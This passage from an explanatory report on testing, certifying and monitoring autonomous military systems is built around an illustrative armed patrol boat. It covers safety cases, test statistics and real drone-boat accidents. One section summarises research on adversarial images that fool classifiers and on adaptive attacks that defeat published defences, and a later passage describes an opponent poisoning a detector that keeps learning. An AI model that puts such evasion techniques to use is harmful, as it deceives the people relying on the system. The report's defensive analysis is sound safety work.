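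Attackers gain from autonomy in the same way. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes a Ukrainian adviser who says that jamming over Kyiv blocks Shaheds guided by GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still hit the city.

These reports are good evidence that onboard guidance works often enough for armies to adopt it widely, but weak evidence of how reliable it is. The 80% figure comes from a forecast and from developers' claims, and a count of successful strikes doesn't give a success rate without the number of attempts. A hit rate also leaves out how often the software follows the wrong object, and if jamming has cut the video, the pilot may not know what the drone hit.

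Much of this autonomy is also brief. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones use machine vision in the final several hundred metres. At 30 m/s, a drone covers 300 m in 10 seconds. Russia's Tyuvik drones similarly home in on a target that an operator has already chosen, according to the developers' description in the Institute for the Study of War report. The success of these drones supports moving the example boat's navigation and collision avoidance on board, but it doesn't justify letting the boat's gun choose targets, because the boat might be out of contact for an hour.

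A wired connection is an alternative to more autonomy for dealing with jamming. Ukraine's National Guard has turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these drones rose from about a fifth of those it uses to 70%. In a busy harbour, a trailing cable would soon tangle in boат propellers, but a cable could connect a gun on a pier or a crewed ship to its operator. If a weapon must keep firing under jamming, a wired connection to a nearby person may be safer than software that works without a connection.

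### Defences against deceived sensors

A secure link doesn't help if the supervisor and the boat both receive false information. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a learned classifier give the wrong answer. Many proposed defences did well against standard attacks but failed against adaptive ones, which are designed to beat a specific defence.

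Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences against deceptive images that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making it hard for an attacker's program to work out which changes to an image would fool the classifier. The researchers adapted their attacks and defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training, which adds deceptive images to the training data, held up better, but the classifier still identified only 47% of altered images correctly in a standard set of small photographs.

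Developers then began to test their own defences against adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 of the newer defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

These experiments let the attacker change individual pixels, which is much harder to do to a camera on a moving boat. The percentages therefore don't apply at sea, but the gap between standard and adaptive tests probably does. The Department of Defense directive requires AI in weapons to be resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing, but sets no pass mark.

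Suppose a supplier's filter catches 95 of 100 deceptive images from a stored collection, but only 40 of 100 after mock attackers have studied the filter. The example boat's safety case should use the second figure, and treat even that as optimistic because a real opponent may have more time. The separate radar is a better safeguard because an opponent has to deceive two kinds of sensor consistently. If the two sensors give conflicting results about whether a craft is there, the boat should avoid the craft's possible position and keep the gun disconnected from any decision about it.

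## Test the system and argue that it is fit to field

A filter that catches 95 of 100 deceptive images in one test and 40 in another shows how much a result depends on the test. No single test of the example boat is both broad and realistic. A simulator can run a million encounters because it simplifies the sea. A real patrol takes place in real conditions, but the boat meets only two craft an hour (all figures for the boat in this section are illustrative).

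The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends alternating between cheap tests and expensive, realistic ones. Testers run large batches of cheap tests on one component, use the results to choose a few realistic tests, and correct their models where the two sets of results disagree. Then they add more components and repeat the cycle.

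### From single components to an active opponent

| Stage | What testers do with the boat | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Run the detector on new images and the planner on prepared situations | Error rates in each condition | Whether the parts work together |
| Simulation | Let the full software steer a simulated boat | Behaviour in many rare or dangerous encounters | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
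| Hardware in the loop | Feed simulated sensor signals to the boat's real computers | Delays, overloads and faults on the real hardware | Effects of spray, salt and vibration |
| Range trials | Send the real boat towards dummy craft in closed waters | Real stopping distances and detection ranges | Very low failure rates |
| Operators and an opponent | Have sailors run the boat while another team tries to defeat it | Human mistakes and weaknesses that nobody predicted | Safety against a better opponent |

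For the component stage, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires a test dataset that the developers never see. The dataset must include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. At the hardware stage, testing might show that the boat's detector needs 0.7 seconds with forty craft in view, although it met its half-second limit on a developer's machine.

A test is of little use if everyone already knows the result. The boat's detector will find a ferry at noon and miss a dinghy in thick fog, so testers should concentrate on the cases in between, such as a wooden hull 200 m away in moderate glare.

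Combinatorial testing helps testers cover those cases. The operating domain had 1,440 combinations of sea state, visibility, craft type, sun position and radio link. Testers can cover every *pair* of conditions in little more than 30 well-chosen runs, because each run tests many pairs. But those runs could all miss a failure that occurs only with a low sun, a wooden hull and a swell together. Covering every set of three conditions takes at least 120 runs.

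Range trials can also use simulated traffic. In live, virtual and constructive testing, real equipment (live) shares a scenario with simulated equipment operated by people (virtual) and with fully simulated forces (constructive). Testers could have the real boat avoid a simulated ferry, so a failed turn would hurt nobody. However, if they insert the ferry directly into the world model, they bypass the cameras and test only planning and control.

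The last stage should use sailors like those who will run the boat, on watches of normal length. According to the manual, testers should evaluate whether users can predict the system's actions and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. The opposing team should choose its own tactics. If it makes 20 attacks and none succeeds, the testers can be 95% confident that this team would succeed in less than about 1 in 7 attacks, though a better team might succeed much more often.

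### Checking the simulator

Testers validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with live results. The Department of Defense guidebook says they should compare the variability of the results as well as the average.

Suppose the simulator predicts that the boat stops from full speed in 255 m on average, with a standard deviation of 5 m. In sea trials the average is close to that, at 257 m, but the standard deviation is 20 m because waves and currents affect each stop differently. When a craft is detected at 300 m, the simulated boat practically never stops too late, but the real boat does so about once in 60 attempts if its stopping distances follow a normal distribution.

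Agreement in one set of conditions is also weak evidence of agreement in others. A simulator that matches the boat's movements in calm water may still be wrong about waves, and one that gets both right may produce unrealistic camera images. The team should therefore state which questions the simulator can be used to answer. One with unrealistic images might be good enough for testing the planner when it is given a correct world model, but not for estimating how often glare hides a dinghy.

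When a trial contradicts the simulator, the guidebook tells testers to find and repair the fault, then rerun the earlier tests. Developers could be tempted to adjust the simulator until it reproduces that one trial. A good safeguard is to record the simulator's predictions before each trial and reserve some trials only for checking it. The guidebook also recommends government-owned simulators, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals.

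Collisions are the hardest events to validate because testers don't want to stage them with people aboard. They can use unoccupied dummy boats and compare the distances in near misses. These tests don't show how a frightened crew would steer, so the results on human reactions remain partly guesswork.

### How long a run without failures has to be

Suppose the true chance of a collision in each encounter is *p*, and the encounters are independent. The chance of getting through *n* encounters without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. For 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that a boat with an unacceptable collision rate would pass it at most 5% of the time:

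e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *p*, or about 3 ÷ *p*

With the boat's allowance of 5 collisions per million encounters, *n* is about 600,000. At two encounters an hour, that many encounters would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years for one boat running continuously. Ten boats would need more than three years, and any update that changed their behaviour would restart the count.

Testing the parts separately is far quicker. The planner may make a dangerous decision in 3 of every 10,000 encounters, and the monitor may miss 1 in 100 of those decisions. A failure during a test doesn't have to end it, but it makes the required test longer:

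| Failures during the test | Encounters for the whole boat | Encounters for the planner | Challenges for the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600,000 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 | 950,000 | 16,000 | 470 |
| 2 | 1,260,000 | 21,000 | 630 |

These are minimum lengths, and a system that only just meets its limit would usually fail a test this short. A planner that makes dangerous decisions at a rate of exactly 3 per 10,000 encounters would have a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 encounters without one. To pass nine times out of ten, its rate would have to be about 30 times lower than the limit.

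A longer simulation is a better option for the planner. In a million simulated encounters, the planner would make about 300 dangerous decisions, enough to estimate its error rate to within about 11%. Those decisions can then serve as the challenges for the monitor. If each encounter lasts two minutes, a hundred computers running at ten times real speed would finish in about 33 hours. According to the guidebook, some decision software can run only in real time, in which case the simulation would take two weeks.

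### What testing the parts assumes

This saving depends on the monitor catching 99% of the mistakes the planner actually makes. If the testers invent obvious ones, such as driving at full speed towards a pier, the monitor may catch all 300. It could still miss 1 in 20 of the planner's subtler mistakes, which would cause 15 collisions per million encounters, three times the allowance.

The cameras and the monitor's radar need tests too. The cameras must miss a craft on the boat's path in no more than 1.1 of every 10,000 encounters, and showing this on ordinary patrols would take about 27,000 encounters without such a miss. Testers can save time by concentrating on glare. If glare affects one encounter in twenty and causes nearly all the misses, the limit in glare is about 1 miss in 450 encounters, and testers can show that the cameras meet it with nearly 1,400 staged encounters in low sun.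 The radar must then detect 300 craft that the cameras missed.

Confidence also falls when several results have to be right together. If the planner and the monitor each pass a separate test at 95% confidence, the confidence that both are within their limits is about 90% (0.95 × 0.95). With the cameras and the radar included, it is about 81%. To restore 95% overall, each of the four tests has to reach nearly 99%, which makes each test almost 50% longer. This calculation is cautious, because one part can be slightly worse than its limit if another is much better. But that margin doesn't protect against a single cause that makes both parts fail.

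The guidebook also recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with earlier knowledge. If the team gives its simulations the weight of 500,000 encounters at sea, it needs only 100,000 real ones. The team should then tell the authority approving the boat that five-sixths of the evidence comes from simulation.

### Proving conventional code

Testing checks a program on some inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that the program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. Engineers can confirm each step of the proof with a program called a proof checker.

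Suppose the boat's monitor starts the backup manoeuvre if the safety margin is below zero and otherwise gives the planner control. It would pass a million tests with ordinary distances. However, a faulty radar reading can make the calculation return "not a number", a value that a computer doesn't treat as below zero. The monitor would then give the planner control although the margin was unknown. Engineers who tried to prove that the planner has control only when the margin is positive would find the error, because the proof would fail. They can fix it by having the monitor give the planner control only if the margin is above zero, and otherwise start the backup manoeuvre.

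Such proofs can take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. The boat's monitor can be much simpler, so even a small programme can reasonably ask for a proof of the monitor's code.

The boat needs a proof that the monitor always takes over in time, not just that the code never crashes. Someone who understands boats still has to write the specification for that proof and check that it is correct.

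Even a valid proof shows only that the code is safe *if* its assumptions are true. The monitor assumes that the boat can slow down at 0.5 m/s² and that its radar reports every craft ahead. If extra fuel makes the boat slower to stop, the monitor will start braking too late even though it follows its specification exactly. Sea trials therefore have to test the assumptions.

According to the guidebook, a validated monitor allows the rest of the system to be certified on weaker evidence. That is reasonable for the planner's own mistakes, but not for errors that cause both the planner and the monitor to fail.

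### Building a safety case

Engineers have to explain in a safety case why the test results are sufficient, and they often draw this argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In GSN, a *goal* is a claim, a *strategy* is the method for dividing it into smaller claims, and a *solution* is the evidence for a claim. *Contexts* are the conditions in which a claim applies, and *assumptions* are statements accepted without proof. Engineers keep dividing goals until they can support each one directly with evidence.

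Contexts can greatly change the meaning of a claim. In the safety case that Yu and colleagues built for a driving system, the top goal is that the system is sufficiently safe to use, but one context limits this claim to a simulator. The claim therefore does not justify using the system on a road.

Here is a short fragment for the boat:

| Element | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The boat has at most 5 collisions per million encounters | Strategy 1 |
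| Context 1 | This software version, within the operating domain, with one boat per supervisor | The approved configuration |
| Strategy 1 | Divide collisions into those from planning errors, undetected craft and mistaken orders from ashore | Goals 2, 3 and 4 |
| Goal 2 | Planning errors cause at most 3 per million | Simulation, the monitor's response to the planner's own errors, and proof of the monitor's code |
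| Goal 3 | Undetected craft cause at most 1.1 per million | Camera trials in glare, and radar trials on craft the cameras missed |
| Goal 4 | Mistaken orders cause at most 0.9 per million | Rehearsed takeovers, with the monitor checking every remote command |
| Assumption 1 | The boat can slow down at 0.5 m/s² | Regular stopping tests |

Goal 4 gets the rest of the allowance. Suppose supervisors take over the steering in 1 of every 100 encounters, and the monitor stops 99 of every 100 dangerous orders. To stay within the allowance, supervisors must then give a dangerous order in at most 9 of every 1,000 takeovers. Testers can show this with about 330 rehearsed takeovers in which no supervisor gives a dangerous order. The limit depends on the monitor being as good at catching people's mistakes as the planner's.

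The fragment has a gap that is easier to spot in this form than in a long report. Strategy 1 works only if its three categories cover every cause of collision, and a jammed rudder isn't in any of them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) requires a "side claim" to justify each such division. For the boat, the team would have to add a goal for mechanical failures and allocate part of the allowance to it.

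Software updates create another problem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional safety case changes little once engineers have validated the design, whereas an outside supplier may update an AI model without the system owner's control. Context 1 therefore names a software version. If the supplier changes the detector, the argument no longer applies until someone has checked which evidence is still valid.

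Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, propose adapting IEC 61508, an established standard for safety-related electronics, for naval vessels using a 2024 technical report on AI. That report separates AI that existing standards can cover, such as fixed rule-based programs, from AI that needs additional methods, such as learned perception. The resulting evidence would become part of the vessel's safety case. They also warn that AMLAS, the York method for learned components, isn't yet tailored to the highest levels of assurance, so following it carefully wouldn't be enough to justify relying on the boat's detector alone.

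### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

People who set out to argue that a boat is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. This confirmation bias is a serious objection to safety cases, particularly when the people writing them work for the builder and the launch date is near. They may treat 300 successful radar detections as strong support without asking whether all 300 involved the same dinghy in calm water. The Nimrod safety case was long and tidy but failed to show that the aircraft was dangerous.

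One reply is to make counter-evidence part of the case. Bloomfield and colleagues use "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. Some contradict the claim, as when the radar misses 5 of 100 wooden boats in a swell. Others weaken the support for it, as when every test used the same dinghy. The people writing the case have to answer each defeater or lower their confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false.

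Authors can still choose weak objections they know how to answer, so people outside the project should write the counter-case. They need access to the raw data, enough time, and an employer that isn't harmed if the boat is late. A useful measure of their independence is whether they have ever stopped or narrowed a release.

The case should also state the level of confidence in each claim. "95% confident from 300 trials, but only in waves below 1 m" is more useful than "adequate". Confidence in a whole argument is harder to calculate, and Bloomfield and colleagues call the methods for calculating it a research topic. A precise overall figure such as 97.3% would therefore be misleading. The authority would find it more useful to see the weakest claims and what would happen if each were wrong.

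### US test rules and the shrinking test office

The Pentagon distinguishes developmental testing, which gives feedback on a design, from operational testing, in which the government checks whether a system works in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing covers how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is.

The 2024 manual governs operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers the boat's detector. It wouldn't cover a planner that had learned by trial and error in a simulator, or one that took instructions through a language model, although these are the parts for which a project most needs guidance.

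The September 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing and has a broader scope, but it is not binding. A companion, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), emphasises testing early enough to influence the system's design and planned use. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that programme offices, testers and operators keep revising their measures together, because good technical scores may not mean good performance in operations.

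GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) examined whether Pentagon policies support this kind of testing. It looked for early involvement of testers, repeated rounds of testing, regular feedback from users, and access to digital twins, which are virtual models of the real system. The policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

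GAO found that many of the problems discovered in tests, which programmes often blame for delays, stem from unrealistic plans made years earlier. This complicates the argument that testing slows programmes down. Air Force testers also said that, historically, they usually didn't share findings until someone had signed the final report. If the boat's builder learns about the glare problem only then, it may have to redesign a finished boat.

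Oversight of operational testing has meanwhile shrunk. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check weapons independently of the people developing them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation to remove what the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) calls redundant and non-essential functions. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office went from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30.

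Some posts have since returned. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 authorised posts in January 2026. Naval warfare had 15 before the cuts, 6 just after them and 8 in January. The office oversaw 173 programmes in 2025, down from 265 in 2024, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some.

Staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know, and that this increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. It didn't identify a defective weapon that had reached troops undetected, though it may be too early for one to appear. The staff's warnings still deserve weight because they do the oversight work themselves.

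The office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026, according to a letter to Hegseth from two members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). A builder of patrol boats can therefore no longer learn from the test failures of earlier systems there. The same letter says the Pentagon hadn't yet addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations.

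A small boat programme might not have been on the oversight list even before the cuts. In February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the "middle tier", a faster acquisition route. The Navy has its own operational test organisation, but the project should also budget for reviewers from outside the Navy.

### When to refuse, and when to approve less

The authority should set release criteria before the final trials, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. It should refuse approval in any of these cases:

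- The gun fires, or could have fired, without a valid authorisation.
- The boat has had a collision or serious near miss that nobody can explain.
- A safeguard that the safety case counts as independent turns out to share a cause of failure with another.
- The software to be fielded differs from the tested version, and nobody has assessed the difference.
- The simulator contradicts the sea trials on a result that the safety case needs.
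- No independent reviewer has seen the raw data.

A long record of successful tests doesn't outweigh a single case of the gun firing without authorisation. One such firing in 10,000 drills looks like a low failure rate, but the fault may recur whenever the same conditions do. The team has to find the cause, fix it and repeat the affected tests.

If the evidence is strong in some conditions and weak in others, a narrower approval is often better. Suppose the radar detects all 300 test craft that the cameras missed in waves below 1 m, but only 57 of 60 in larger waves. Its true miss rate in the larger waves could be as high as 1 in 8. Undetected craft alone would then cause up to 14 collisions per million encounters, nearly three times the allowance. The authority could approve patrols in waves below 1 m and refuse the rest of the operating domain until there is more evidence.

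It can also approve the boat without its gun, with a lower top speed, or for use in one harbour only. Each restriction has to remove the risk it is meant to address. Disconnecting the gun, for example, does not prevent collisions. The boat must also be able to detect when it reaches a limit, so a wave limit is of little use if the boat can't measure waves. Software should enforce the restrictions where possible.

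An urgent threat may justify accepting weaker evidence, because people can also die if no boat is on patrol. The authority should then record which criterion the boat failed, how much risk this may add and who is exposed to it. The approval should have an expiry date, after which the boat stays in harbour unless the team has supplied the missing evidence.

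## Monitor, update and withdraw the system in service

When an approval expires, someone has to judge whether the boat is still as safe as its safety case predicted. Operating the boats in service provides far more evidence for this judgement than trials can. Ten of the example boats, each spending 5,000 hours a year at sea, would together meet about 100,000 craft in a year (all figures for the boat in this section are illustrative). Hodge and colleagues argue that the safety case must also show that a system will stay safe throughout its deployment, because its surroundings change.

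### What to record, and when to act

The boat should save its sensor data, world model, commands and monitor decisions from the two minutes before and after any unusual event. It should also save some ordinary encounters at random. A camera that misses a dinghy raises no alarm, so engineers who keep only recordings of alarms may never find out. An enemy might capture the boat, so it should encrypt the recordings, and the crew ashore should remove them after each patrol.

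The safety case gives the normal rate for most of these events, and the team can set limits that chance alone would rarely exceed. These are monthly limits for the whole fleet, which meets about 8,300 craft a month:

| What the team counts | Investigate | Restrict | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures from the operating domain | A boat recognises one late | Two late recognitions in similar conditions | A boat keeps patrolling after its own readings show that it is outside |
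| Monitor interventions (normally 2.5) | 6 | 8 | The monitor fails to act when it should |
| Overrides, when a supervisor takes over the steering (normally 83) | 110 | 4 dangerous orders that the monitor has to block | A boat ignores an order to stop |
| Near misses, meaning unplanned passes within 50 m | Every one | Two with the same cause | One that nobody can explain |
| Shifts in sensor data, such as craft first detected inside 300 m (normally 83) | 110 | 125 | The monitor's radar fails its check against a known buoy |

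The navy might restrict the boats by capping their speed or banning patrols in low sun. It can withdraw one boat, every boat with the same software, or only the gun. If a boat's radar fails, only that boat stays in harbour, but if a boat fails to stop when ordered, the navy should bring in the whole fleet until engineers know the cause. If any gun fires without a valid authorisation, the navy should disconnect all the guns.

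The limits have to rise and fall with traffic. If twice as many yachts are out in August, most of these counts will double even though nothing is wrong.

A shift in sensor data can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car's sign detector. A Chinese road sign is outside the operating domain of a car built for Europe, so the remedy is to keep the car within that domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may have too few training images, so the developers need more data. The model may also fail to learn a sign despite having enough images, in which case the developers need to change the training. A loose camera mounting can also cause a shift, and a mechanic can fix that without any change to the model.

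### A fault that shows up before the collision

The boat's planner normally makes a dangerous decision in 3 of every 10,000 encounters, and the monitor stops 99 of every 100 of them. If an update raised the planner's rate to 12 in 10,000, the fleet would have a collision from planning errors about once every ten months, so a navy that waited for one could run the faulty planner for most of a year. Monitor interventions would rise immediately, from 2.5 a month to about 10.

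| Monthly limit | Chance of a false alarm in a normal month | Chance of reaching the limit in the fault's first month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 interventions | 4% | 93% |
| 8 interventions | 0.4% | 78% |

A limit of 6 causes a false alarm about once every two years, which is acceptable for an investigation. A limit of 8 causes one about once every 20 years, which suits a restriction that reduces patrol time.

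The pattern of interventions also helps engineers locate the fault. If the interventions began after the update and involve all ten boats, the planner is the likely cause. If one boat has three interventions in a month, engineers should check its steering gear first, because that would happen by chance somewhere in the fleet only about once every four years.

A fall in interventions can also be a bad sign. If the monitors' radars stop detecting small craft, interventions stop and the log shows no problems. Two months without an intervention would happen by chance only about once in 150 times, so after such a gap the team should send out a dummy craft to test the monitors.

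### Updating a model that the enemy is studying

A retrained detector is a new component, because training can change any of the numbers inside it. A version retrained to detect a new type of attack boat may have become worse at detecting dinghies.

Regression tests, which run the old and new detectors on the same recorded encounters, should list every encounter that changed from a pass to a fail, because an update can add new failures even when it reduces the total. Suppose that in 2,000 encounters the old detector detects 20 craft late and the new one 18. The new detector has fixed 12 of the old failures and added 10 of its own. If those 10 are all wooden boats in glare, the update has made the autonomous boat more dangerous where it was already weakest.

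The simplest policy is to freeze the model. A frozen model gives the same answer to the same input, so tests stay valid and investigators can replay an accident. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends fixed models for early uses in British military aircraft. But an enemy can study a frozen model for as long as it stays in service. If the enemy switches to low grey boats that the detector misses, the approved version is no longer safe.

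At the other extreme, the model could keep learning at sea. Each boat would soon have a different detector that nobody had tested. An opponent could also manipulate what the detectors learn, for example by sailing the same boat past harmlessly every day before using it in an attack. The Military Aviation Authority expects safety functions that adapt in use to bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers better understand how to assure them.

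The third option is to approve a range of changes in advance, along with the tests that each new version must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts plans of this kind for some medical devices that use machine learning. For the example boat, the plan could let the team retrain the detector on new images but not change the monitor, the operating domain or the way the gun receives authorisation. An update might then take ten days:

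1. **Days 1 to 3:** The team collects and labels images of the new attack boat and retrains the detector.
2. **Day 4:** It runs the regression tests on the boat's real computers.
3. **Days 5 to 10:** All ten boats run the new detector in the background while the old one stays in control.

The background run covers about 1,600 encounters without putting anyone at risk. The old detector would be late in about 16 of them, so a rise to 30 would stand out. The run only tests the new version on ordinary traffic, so the navy also has to build or borrow a low grey boat and stage some approaches. The new version should then take control of one boat in the fleet before the rest. Until that is complete, the fleet should slow down or avoid the waters where the grey boats operate.

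This third option suits the example boat best, but its legal position is unclear. The US weapons directive requires a new senior review when a reviewed weapon changes "substantially", but nobody has defined how much retraining that allows. British policy is also unfinished. The Ministry of Defence describes its AI directive as in many ways an "aiming point", and asks projects that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

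### What the Pentagon's September 2026 instruction permits

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect on 8 September and covers nearly all of the department's software. It exempts research and prototype software in certain budget categories until it enters acquisition or operational use. The instruction favours frequent releases, delegates decisions to the lowest practical level, and treats testing as continuous instead of a "final gate". Testers may accept data from systems in operation as evidence if the conditions were realistic enough. A patrol boat team could therefore release updates every week if it had the evidence.

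The department's organisations must set performance benchmarks for each AI capability, check them before deployment and monitor them in operation. Software must have a way to recover or return to an earlier version. A person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

These requirements are sensible, but they leave important decisions to each project. The instruction gives no figure for how far a benchmark may fall before a boat has to stop. Human approval works for AI-written code that an engineer can read, but nobody can judge a retrained detector by reading millions of changed numbers, so the reviewer needs the regression results. Returning to an earlier version can also bring back a weakness that the enemy already exploits, so the team should combine it with a restriction. Even if tests run continuously, someone outside the development team should be able to refuse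 a release.

The instruction makes the software acquisition pathway, a faster purchasing route, the preferred one for all software programmes. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether that route suits AI, with its changing data and models. The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October, speeds up the accreditation of suppliers' software and will soon use frontier AI models for security testing, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). That could shorten the wait for an urgent fix, but passing security tests doesn't show that a detector will recognise a fishing boat.

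### Accidents and failed tests

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is building for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off. The crash destroyed the jet but injured no one, and it is one of the few recent accidents with a published official cause. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the autopilot was newly designed. The company and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, and the model was flying again by 21 May with corrected software.

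General Atomics doesn't explain which check should have caught the error. The example boat has a similar weakness, because its monitor underestimates the stopping distance when the boat carries extra fuel. A braking test on the way out of harbour would reveal this before the boat met any traffic.

The NTSB published findings in October 2026 on the August 2024 collision between an uncrewed NOAA boat and a pleasure craft. The pleasure craft ran over the 16-foot NOAA boat while the latter was collecting water samples, according to Swanson (2026) in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*. The NOAA boat was hard to detect, and the people responsible for it weren't monitoring it properly, as Schuler (2026) reports in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*. The NTSB made six recommendations and found that no standard covers how visible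 such boats must be or how they should avoid collisions. The case is civilian, but the example boat also depends on other crews seeing it whenever it stops to let them pass.

Almost everything the public knows about the US Navy's drone boat trials comes from the press. In May 2025, boats in a planned launch of 30 rejected their inputs and idled, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post hostile to the software's maker, Anduril. Personnel were still towing boats ashore at 9 a.m. the next day. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors raised concerns in a follow-up report. Idling may be a reasonable backup manoeuvre for one boat, but many boats with the same software idling together are a hazard to everyone nearby.

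Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* quotes a fuller account of the 2025 towing accident that threw a support boat's captain into the water. The support boat was towing a drone boat that ran L3Harris software. Staff were supposed to leave the autonomy off until the drone boat was far out at sea, but it somehow came on under tow. The software then tried to keep the drone boat 80 m from every other object, including the vessel towing it. The drone boat sped up, slowed down and swerved until the towboat capsized. The captain had no way to take control.

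The rule of keeping 80 m away from everything caused this accident, though it is a good rule in open water. The safeguard failed because it was only a procedure, with no physical lock to enforce it. The example boat's stop button wouldn't have helped much either, because it is on the hull, at the far end of the towline. A better design would cut power to the engines whenever a line is attached to the towing point.

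In the July 2025 collision off California, officials were trying to fix a software fault on a stalled drone boat when another hit it, Reuters reported. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes footage of the stalled boat adrift as the other approaches at high speed from starboard. Collision avoidance on the moving boat either failed or was off, and nobody stopped it in time. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit afterwards indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to Reuters. L3Harris stands by the safety of its product.

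Suppliers' explanations also need independent checks. A Ghost drone made by Anduril spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany in early 2025. Reuters reported that Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which the company said it had fixed. That may well be right, but a supplier has an interest in reporting a simple problem that it has already fixed.

### Why programmes rarely share their failures

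A navy has good reason to hide from an enemy what its boats fail to detect, and suppliers have reasons to hide failures from their competitors. The two boats in the California collision came from rival builders, and L3Harris was one of several companies supplying control software for the trials, so each company may hold only part of the evidence. Allies face a further delay, because someone has to clear each classified report before they can read it.

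Often nobody has the job of collecting the lessons. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon, and found that none of the agencies was systematically collecting lessons from them. Officials said they weren't prepared to contribute lessons to a shared government repository because their own policies didn't require them to collect any. All four agencies agreed to change this.

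Public databases can't fill the gap. The OECD's AI incident monitor draws on news reports. Its entry on the Navy trials, *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), has an AI-generated summary that attributes the accidents to software glitches and omits the human errors that Reuters also reported. Official reviews can be slow to become public. GAO completed a classified report on the Navy's autonomous systems in 2025, but an unclassified version came out only in June 2026, as Ceder (2026) reports in *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*.

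Civil aviation has a better reporting system. In the United States, crews can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The regulator, a separate agency, usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that crews report promptly. The scheme works because crews trust NASA and gain something by reporting.

Secrecy makes this harder, but the US Air Force has published the cause of a crash without revealing the operation. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026) covers a remotely piloted aircraft that crashed in the Middle East region in August 2025. The release withholds the exact location but attributes the crash to a chafed wire in the fuel control unit, which starved the engine of fuel. Other operators don't need the location to inspect their own wiring.

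Perception failures are more sensitive because knowing their cause may help an enemy plan an attack. If one of the example boats detects a dinghy late in glare, the report should go to everyone who uses that detector within two days, through classified channels if necessary. It should include the hull type, sun angle, detection distance and software version, but not the harbour or patrol route. Allies and other suppliers could receive a less detailed version once a fix is in place.

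A military scheme would also need an office outside the commands and programmes that want the boats in service. Removing names doesn't protect a sailor when only one unit operates that type of boat, so the rules must also forbid retaliation. The office also needs to know each unit's hours at sea and number of encounters, because a unit that reports ten near misses may have sailed more or reported more honestly than one that reports two.

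### Access to suppliers' data and models

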